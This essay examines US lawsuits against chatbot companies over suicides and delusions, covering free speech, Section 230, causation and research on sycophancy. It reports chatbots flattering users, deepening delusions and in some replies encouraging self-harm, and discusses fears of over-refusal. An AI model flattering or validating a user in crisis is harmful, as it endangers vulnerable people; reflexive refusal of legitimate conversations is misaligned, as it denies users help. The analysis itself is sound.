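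Goldman calls the doubt "clearly, categorically, unambiguously wrong", arguing that speech means stringing words together. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticizes the ruling. FIRE points out that Barrett wrote only for herself and suggested only that the answer "might" differ. FIRE argues that a model's output reflects its developers' choices of training material and feedback, as well as the user's requests. It also argues that a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character is much like interactive fan fiction, which courts would protect.

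Defamation suits give FIRE another argument, because a statement must be speech to defame anyone. Courts have been applying defamation law to AI output. In 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in one such case, partly because ChatGPT's disclaimers meant that no reasonable reader would take the output as fact, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that represents a defendant in *Garcia*. In July 2026 a court ordered Google to defend a similar suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). But these cases also help the families, because if AI output can defame, it can be speech and still expose a company to damages.

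The main reply to FIRE is that no human intends the chatbot's words. A University of Colorado law clinic argued this in a brief for three youth groups. Grigic explains in *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case* that the model generates text statistically, without a human's expressive purpose. The clinic compared this to copyright law, which does not protect work that no human created.

This reply seems too broad. Developers may not choose each sentence, but they train a model to be warm, cautious or flattering. Listeners can also have rights even when the speaker has none. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad, relying on the recipients' rights. FIRE warns that if AI output were not speech, the government could forbid chatbots to criticize officials or to mention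 the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War. Barthold (2026) similarly argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that protecting AI speech is better than letting the government decide what AI may say.

A judge could avoid that danger by treating the output as speech and then asking whether this kind of lawsuit is allowed. Courts already award damages for fraud and for a doctor's careless advice, which both consist largely of words. The companies would answer that a chatbot is not a doctor and that judges should not invent new exceptions. Arguing about that seems more useful than arguing about whether a chatbot's output is speech.

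The settlement in *Garcia* left the question open. Character Technologies, with FIRE's support, had asked for permission to appeal immediately, but no appeals court ruled. Judge Conway never reconsidered her provisional view in light of evidence.

The next ruling may come from a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, saying that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. In April 2026 a federal judge in California let another wrongful death suit against OpenAI proceed,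 but that ruling concerned overlapping state cases, not speech, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). As of early December 2026, no reported decision appears to settle whether a companion chatbot's output is protected speech.

### How Section 230 works

Section 230 protects a company from a claim only when three conditions hold. The company must provide an interactive computer service, which includes most websites and apps. The claim must treat the company as the publisher or speaker of information. And that information must come from "another information content provider", meaning someone other than the company.

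The last condition is the hardest for a chatbot company to meet. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so the same text can have more than one provider. A company that helped create the text may lose protection.

In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, limited Section 230's protection for websites that help shape what users post. The site required people looking for housing to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to match them. The court held that the site had contributed materially to the alleged discrimination, so Section 230 did not protect that part of its service, though it did protect an open comment box where users wrote whatever they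 liked.

A plaintiff can also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued the maker of Snapchat after their sons died in a high-speed car crash. They said a feature that displayed a user's speed had encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit let the case proceed because the parents were suing Snap as a product designer, and the company's duty to make a reasonably safe product did not depend on what any user posted.

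### Does a chatbot write its own words?

The argument for protecting chatbots is that their material comes from other people. A model learns from text that others wrote and responds to a user's prompt. Defendants may therefore say that it only "remixes" existing information, an argument that Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* rejects. Character.AI could make this argument somewhat more strongly than OpenAI, because its users could write a character's name, description and definition. But Garcia alleged that those characters relied mainly on the company's programming and training data.

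Users play a larger part when they deliberately get around a safeguard. The legal scholar Jess Miers told Reason that liability is hard to justify when a company has taken reasonable precautions and a user defeats them. Goldman has suggested that courts might treat the model and the user as co-creators, a status with no clear precedent. But under Section 230's "in part" wording, a company whose model is a co-creator could still lose its protection.

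The argument that Section 230 does not protect chatbots is stronger. A chatbot composes sentences that often appear nowhere in its training data. The law professor Eugene Volokh observes that people also build sentences from words and patterns they have met before, and they can still be liable for defamation. A prompt such as "I feel hopeless" does not determine whether the chatbot will suggest a crisis line or encourage the user to die. If the answer causes the harm, the model contributed much more directly than Roommates.com did with its questionnaire. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said that it does not cover generative AI, although judges give little weight to what legislators say decades after passing a law.

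Character Technologies based its motion in *Garcia* on the First Amendment, not Section 230, but OpenAI invoked Section 230 in its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit. No reported ruling has yet applied Section 230 to a suicide or delusion that a plaintiff attributes to a chatbot. The broader question of whether a generative model creates content or only hosts it was still undecided in January 2026, according to Swift (2026) in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI*.

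The closest cases concern fraudulent Facebook ads. In *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), a federal judge in California rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because the company's AI tools had allegedly contributed to the ad copy. The defence succeeded in *Suddeth v. Meta*, where the plaintiffs complained about algorithms that spread the ads. Goldman reported in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) that the *Bouck* plaintiffs later lost because federal securities law overrode their claims. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that *Bouck* was an early ruling that binds no other court. But the ruling suggests that a company has less protection for text its AI helps to write than for text it only distributes.

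Section 230 has also become less useful for ending cases early. In August 2026, a Ninth Circuit panel dismissed Meta's early appeals in the social media cases in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026). A company that loses a Section 230 argument at the start must now usually wait until the end of the case to appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026) that websites will have to fight long and costly suits over their users' speech. The decision applies in federal court, so it does not directly govern the coordinated OpenAI cases in California's state courts.

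### The verdict against Meta and Google

The closest test of separating design from content came in Los Angeles in 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Meta asked the judge to overturn the $6 million verdict under Section 230, arguing that the woman was addicted to what other people had posted and not to the platforms themselves, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The judge refused in June, Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports.

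The outcome shows that a plaintiff can win a verdict on a design claim and keep it, at least in the trial court. It does not bind the judge in the OpenAI cases, and a higher court could still side with Meta. Another California judge took a similar view of Section 230 in February, when she tentatively refused to dismiss the state's suit over TikTok's allegedly addictive features, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026).

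Chatbot companies have a weaker defense than Meta under Section 230 because they cannot easily blame other users for the harmful messages, but they may have a stronger one under the First Amendment. Jurors can judge autoplay and endless scrolling without judging anyone's ideas because these features work the same way whatever videos appear. They can also judge a chatbot's missing age checks or alerts this way, but they cannot judge its flattery without judging what it says.

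Goldman argued in May 2025 that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment prevents the government from requiring them. The Supreme Court weakened that argument a month later in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, which upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify users' ages. The ruling concerned sexual material that the state may keep from minors, so it does not settle whether a court could require age checks for a general chatbot.

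The two defences also conflict, because claiming a chatbot's words as the company's own expression makes it harder to argue that they came from someone else. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a suit over the death of a ten-year-old girl, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech and so fell outside Section 230's protection. Other courts may disagree, but that reasoning fits a chatbot's original sentences better than it fits a feed of other people's videos.

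### What liability might cost

Sceptics also argue that liability would be bad policy even if the Constitution allowed it. Character Technologies compared Garcia's suit to earlier campaigns against violent video games and music, as Futurism reported. FIRE makes the same comparison, arguing that new media have always met with fear and attempts at control. In her Senate testimony, *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia instead likened chatbots to tobacco, cars without seatbelts and unsafe toys. Alarm about new products has sometimes been foolish and sometimes justified, so neither set of comparisons can replace evidence about chatbots. The comparison with music also omits the feature that matters most in these cases, which is that a chatbot can reply to a user who mentions suicide.

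Liability could also hurt people who have nobody else to talk to. A company may have to pay if a user dies, but the law does not reward it for the users its chatbot helps, so it has a reason to turn away anyone who seems vulnerable. When Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors in late 2025, teenagers who found the chats comforting lost access along with those at risk.

Supporters of liability can reply that doctors and drug makers face the same imbalance and still treat sick people. Jurors applying California's risk-benefit test must also consider what other users would lose under a safer design. This only partly answers the objection, because jurors will hear from the parents of a dead child but probably not from users the design helped. But lonely users are also at greater risk if a chatbot starts encouraging suicidal thoughts, because there may be nobody else to notice.

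Judge Conway let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component of Character.AI. Goldman fears that any company licensing a model to others could become liable for whatever they build. Developers might then keep their models to themselves, leaving the market to a few large firms. The allegations against Google were more specific, however. Garcia said that Google helped to integrate its own models into the app and that Google's researchers had warned of the dangers. A company that licenses a model to a stranger could point to those differences, though it might have to spend heavily on lawyers to do so.

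The strongest objection is that liability would make chatbots refuse too much. FIRE predicts that developers would limit their chatbots to "the most safe, anodyne, and bland ideas". The easiest way to avoid a suit over suicide might be to refuse every conversation that mentions it. That would shut out novelists, grieving parents, and people who want to talk about suicidal thoughts but are in no immediate danger.

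Lawsuits can also produce better safeguards. *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (Payne, 2025) reports that Character.AI announced protections for children and suicide-prevention resources on the day Garcia sued. A court could also order narrow measures, such as firm refusals to give information about suicide methods, without making ChatGPT end every conversation about suicide.

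## Do chatbots cause suicide and delusions?

A family that overcomes the free-speech and Section 230 defences still has to prove that the chatbot caused the death. In California, jurors ask whether the company's conduct was a "substantial factor", meaning more than a remote or trivial one. The conduct need not be the only cause, but it isn't a substantial factor if the person would have died anyway. Jurors therefore have to consider whether the same person, with the same troubles, would have died without it. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a student article from the University of Minnesota, predicts that the negligence and wrongful-death claims will depend on causation and the facts of each case.

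Courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own decision, so an earlier wrong didn't count as its legal cause. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a careless defendant is liable if the carelessness caused an uncontrollable impulse to suicide, but not if the person understood the act and could have refrained. That rule could weaken claims by families whose relatives discussed suicide with a chatbot for months, because long planning doesn't look like an uncontrollable impulse.

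The families' best answer is that an act does not usually break the chain of causation if the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A hospital that fails to watch a suicidal patient cannot call the patient's suicide an independent event. OpenAI can reply that it does not have a hospital's duties, citing *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), where the California Supreme Court held that pastors who counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to send him to a professional. But the Raines accuse OpenAI of making their son's condition worse, not just of failing to get him help.

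### OpenAI's defence in the Raine case

In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI says that Adam Raine's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The company says Adam told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it (Carrier Management, 2025). OpenAI also blames his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). He allegedly broke rules that required a parent's permission and banned using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards (Gizmodo). OpenAI also says in its defense that ChatGPT repeatedly referred him to help.

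The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, answered that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", Futurism reported. The family has a strong case that the harm was foreseeable. OpenAI's software had allegedly flagged hundreds of Adam's messages, and a company that builds safeguards for suicidal users expects to have such users. Fortune (2025) also reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. ChatGPT's count is less telling than it looks, because a message urging someone to call a crisis line also mentions suicide.

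Adam's history is a better argument for OpenAI, because it suggests that ChatGPT did not give him the idea of suicide. But it doesn't show that he would have died without the chatbot. In 2023 about 12.8 million American adults seriously considered suicide, according to a federal survey, and about 49,000 Americans died by it. The comparison is rough, but the great majority of people who consider suicide survive the year. Under tort law, a victim's fragility also generally doesn't excuse a defendant who harms him.

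More of the evidence may become public. In a December 2025 update to *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said the Raines had chosen to keep only part of the chat transcripts under seal.

### How training can produce flattery

The families say a chatbot could deepen a crisis partly because of how it is trained. Developers score many of a model's answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Part of the score can come from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like being agreed with, so a model trained on their approval can learn to agree with them even when they are wrong or in danger.

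In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that, among other changes, added a reward based on users' ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Some expert testers had felt that the model seemed slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It finished the rollout on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later.

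This is good evidence that a company's training choices can make a chatbot more sycophantic. But the update can't explain Adam's death on April 11, because it came two weeks later. His parents have to base their case on the version of GPT-4o from before the update, although OpenAI admits that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in that model "for a while".

Experiments suggest that chatbot flattery affects people. Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Science*, had participants discuss personal conflicts with either a more sycophantic model or a less sycophantic one. Those who talked to the more sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted that model more, so training models on user approval can reward flattery.

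A mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues (2026) shows how such small shifts could grow into a delusion. The model's imaginary user reasons perfectly, but the chatbot picks information to suit what the user already believes. The user assumes this information is a fair sample, becomes more confident and states the belief more strongly, and the chatbot again picks information to match. The user's confidence can keep growing this way even if everything the chatbot reports is true. Real patients don't reason perfectly, and the model doesn't show how often this happens.

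A chatbot's memory may make matters worse by carrying a user's beliefs from one conversation into the next. OpenAI saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

### Testing newer models on real conversations

Some of the best evidence about chatbots' behaviour comes from people who say they were harmed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages, most of them exchanged with GPT-4o, from 19 such users. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. Because the researchers sought out people who had been harmed and found many of them through a support group, these percentages don't show how chatbots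 respond to typical users.

A follow-up study, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models on the same kind of material. It took conversations from 18 users and had each model write its own reply at successive points. The original chatbots had facilitated harm in 11.7% of the replies tested, while GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced, did so in less than 1%. GPT-5.4 discouraged harm 63.2% of the time, compared with 25.0% for the original chatbots. Progress across the industry was uneven, and one version of Grok 4.20 facilitated harm in 11.6% of replies.

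Failures to discourage self-harm were still more common in long conversations, rising from 30.0% to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. In October 2025, OpenAI had reported over 95% reliability in long conversations, but it used its own test and its own definition of a good answer. I would give the independent result more weight, although the two tests measure different things.

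Lawyers may want to replay a dead user's conversation in the same way, to see what a safer model would have written, but a replay can make even the original model look safer than it was. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-4o produced delusional content in 50.3% of replies when the researchers reran it, compared with 86.2% in the original conversations. They had deliberately chosen harmful passages, so some drop was likely, but the replay also lacked ChatGPT's memory and possibly some of its hidden instructions.

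### Why counting distressed users is not enough

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder calculated that, with roughly 800 million weekly users, this comes to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The two groups may overlap, and OpenAI warned that its software produces false positives, which matter a great deal when such conversations are so rare.

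These numbers measure how many people a bad answer could reach, but not whether ChatGPT helped, harmed or did neither. If 1.2 million people discuss suicide with it in one week, the count is the same whether it calms most of them or makes most of them worse.

Deaths among users also can't show whether chatbots cause suicide. The world's suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, around 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, and some of them would have talked to it about dying.

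Researchers need to compare similar people who used different chatbots, or none. OpenAI is well placed to do this because it already tests new versions on small groups of users and compares their ratings and usage. If it also compared signs of crisis, with proper privacy protections, it could learn whether one version leaves people worse off than another.

### What studies of users have found

The largest experiment so far is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), a joint trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it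 and less sociable with other people.

The researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so the trial can't prove that heavy use causes loneliness, although news reports sometimes treat it as proof. Lonelier people may have talked for longer. The researchers did randomly assign the type of conversation, so the trial can show its effects. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended ones. Nobody was assigned to avoid chatbots, so the trial can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it.

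The trial also provides little evidence about the cases in court. Its heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, while Adam Raine's use allegedly reached almost four hours a day. The trial didn't measure suicidal thoughts or delusions as outcomes.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either chat daily with an AI companion or play word games for 21 days, and found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is evidence that companions don't harm the average user within weeks, but a trial of that size would almost certainly miss a harm that affected one user in 10,000.

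Surveys of people who already use companions have given less reassuring results. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained use predicts less interaction with other people, which in turn predicts lower well-being. But many of these surveys leave the cause unclear. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), for instance, found that heavier users had smaller social networks, but couldn't determine whether using chatbots had led them to withdraw from people or they had turned to chatbots because they had few people to talk to.

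Some studies have also found benefits. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. That finding should be taken seriously, but the survey couldn't include users who had died. Lawsuits have the opposite bias because they leave out suicides that chatbots helped prevent. Moore and colleagues also describe a randomized trial in which a chatbot reduced symptoms in adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, compared with people on a waiting list. That result doesn't easily apply to companion apps, which may behave very differently from a chatbot designed for treatment.

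Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, and two colleagues searched the psychiatric notes of 53,974 patients for mentions of chatbots. They found mentions in the notes of 126 patients. For 38 of them, the notes were compatible with harm from chatbot use, including 11 patients with delusions and six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Another 32 seemed to use chatbots constructively, for instance for company or to learn about their illness. Staff had not routinely asked about chatbots, so the study doesn't measure how common such harm is. The notes also don't show what would have happened to those patients without a chatbot.

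### The argument over "AI psychosis"

In 2023, Østergaard suggested that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, because the conversations feel real while the technology remains mysterious. He now argues in Aarhus University's *New research* that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. In *Delusions by design?*, Morrin and colleagues (2025) similarly warned that a chatbot may mirror and amplify delusional ideas, but they left open whether it can cause psychosis in someone with no existing vulnerability.

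Other specialists see AI psychosis as an old illness with new content. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that people with psychosis have built new technologies into their delusions for over a century. A 1919 paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them. Carlbring and Andersson (2025) also argue that AI psychosis is "not a new threat". On this view, a patient who believes that ChatGPT is sending messages from God might once have believed the same of the radio.

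Unlike a radio, a chatbot can answer the user, agree with him and help him work out the details of a delusion. It can therefore strengthen the delusion in a way that earlier technologies mostly couldn't, though this doesn't prove that the chatbot started it.

Individual cases are hard to interpret for the same reason. Pierre and colleagues (2025) described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot, which told her she wasn't crazy. She had also been short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas's *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (2026) describes a 19-year-old who was already in treatment for psychosis when he began spending most evenings with an AI. The chatbot can't have caused his illness, but it might have interfered with his recovery. His worsening illness might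 equally have drawn him to the chatbot.

Terms like "AI-induced psychosis" have critics. *The Parallel Consultation* points out that existing evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions" because psychosis can also involve hallucinations and disorganized thinking. Using a term like "AI-induced psychosis" in court would also assume that the chatbot caused the psychosis, which the plaintiff has to prove.

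I find the amplifier view the most plausible on present evidence. It fits the chat logs, the psychiatric cases and what is known about sycophancy, and it doesn't assume that chatbots make healthy people ill. It would also be enough to support many lawsuits, because a company can be liable for making an existing illness worse.

The American Psychological Association has called for precautions while that debate continues. In early 2025 it urged the Federal Trade Commission to investigate chatbots that pose as therapists, as one of the characters Sewell Setzer talked to allegedly did. In a June 2025 advisory, it warned that teenagers may be less likely than adults to question what a chatbot tells them, and asked companies to add safeguards for simulated relationships. In November 2025 it advised people not to use chatbots as a substitute for a qualified professional, citing a lack of evidence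 and regulation. These recommendations support stronger safeguards, but they are not findings that chatbots have caused deaths.

### From a general risk to one death

In lawsuits over drugs and chemicals, courts often separate general causation, whether a product can cause a disease, from specific causation, whether it caused this person's disease. Statistics can sometimes help with both. If people exposed to a product have *R* times the usual risk, and the product only ever adds risk, then the share of cases among them that would not have happened without it is roughly:

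(*R* − 1) / *R*

A product that doubles the risk of an illness accounts for half of the cases among its users, while one that raises the risk by 20% accounts for one in six. This is why some courts look for at least a doubling before they accept statistics as proof that a product more likely than not caused one person's illness.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of *R* for chatbots and suicide. Even a good estimate could mislead, because chatbots may also prevent suicides. A chatbot that prevented 30 suicides and caused 10 would lower the overall death rate among its users. That average benefit is relevant to whether the design was reasonable, but it doesn't refute the 10 families' claims that the chatbot caused their relatives' deaths.

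These cases come with a written record of the exposure, which chemical cases usually lack. The most useful passages will be those where the user was still undecided. If a teenager writes that he wants to tell his parents and the chatbot talks him out of it, jurors can identify a specific moment when a different answer might have saved him. Several months of general flattery is much weaker evidence, as is an answer containing information he had already found elsewhere.

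In a delusion case, jurors would want to know whether the belief came before the heavy use, and whether it faded when the use stopped. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a plaintiff who brought his delusions to ChatGPT and says it deepened them. He has to distinguish its effect from the normal course of bipolar disorder, but he doesn't have to prove that it caused his illness. Recovery after he gave up the chatbot would help his case, unless he started medication in the same week, since the medication could also explain the recovery.
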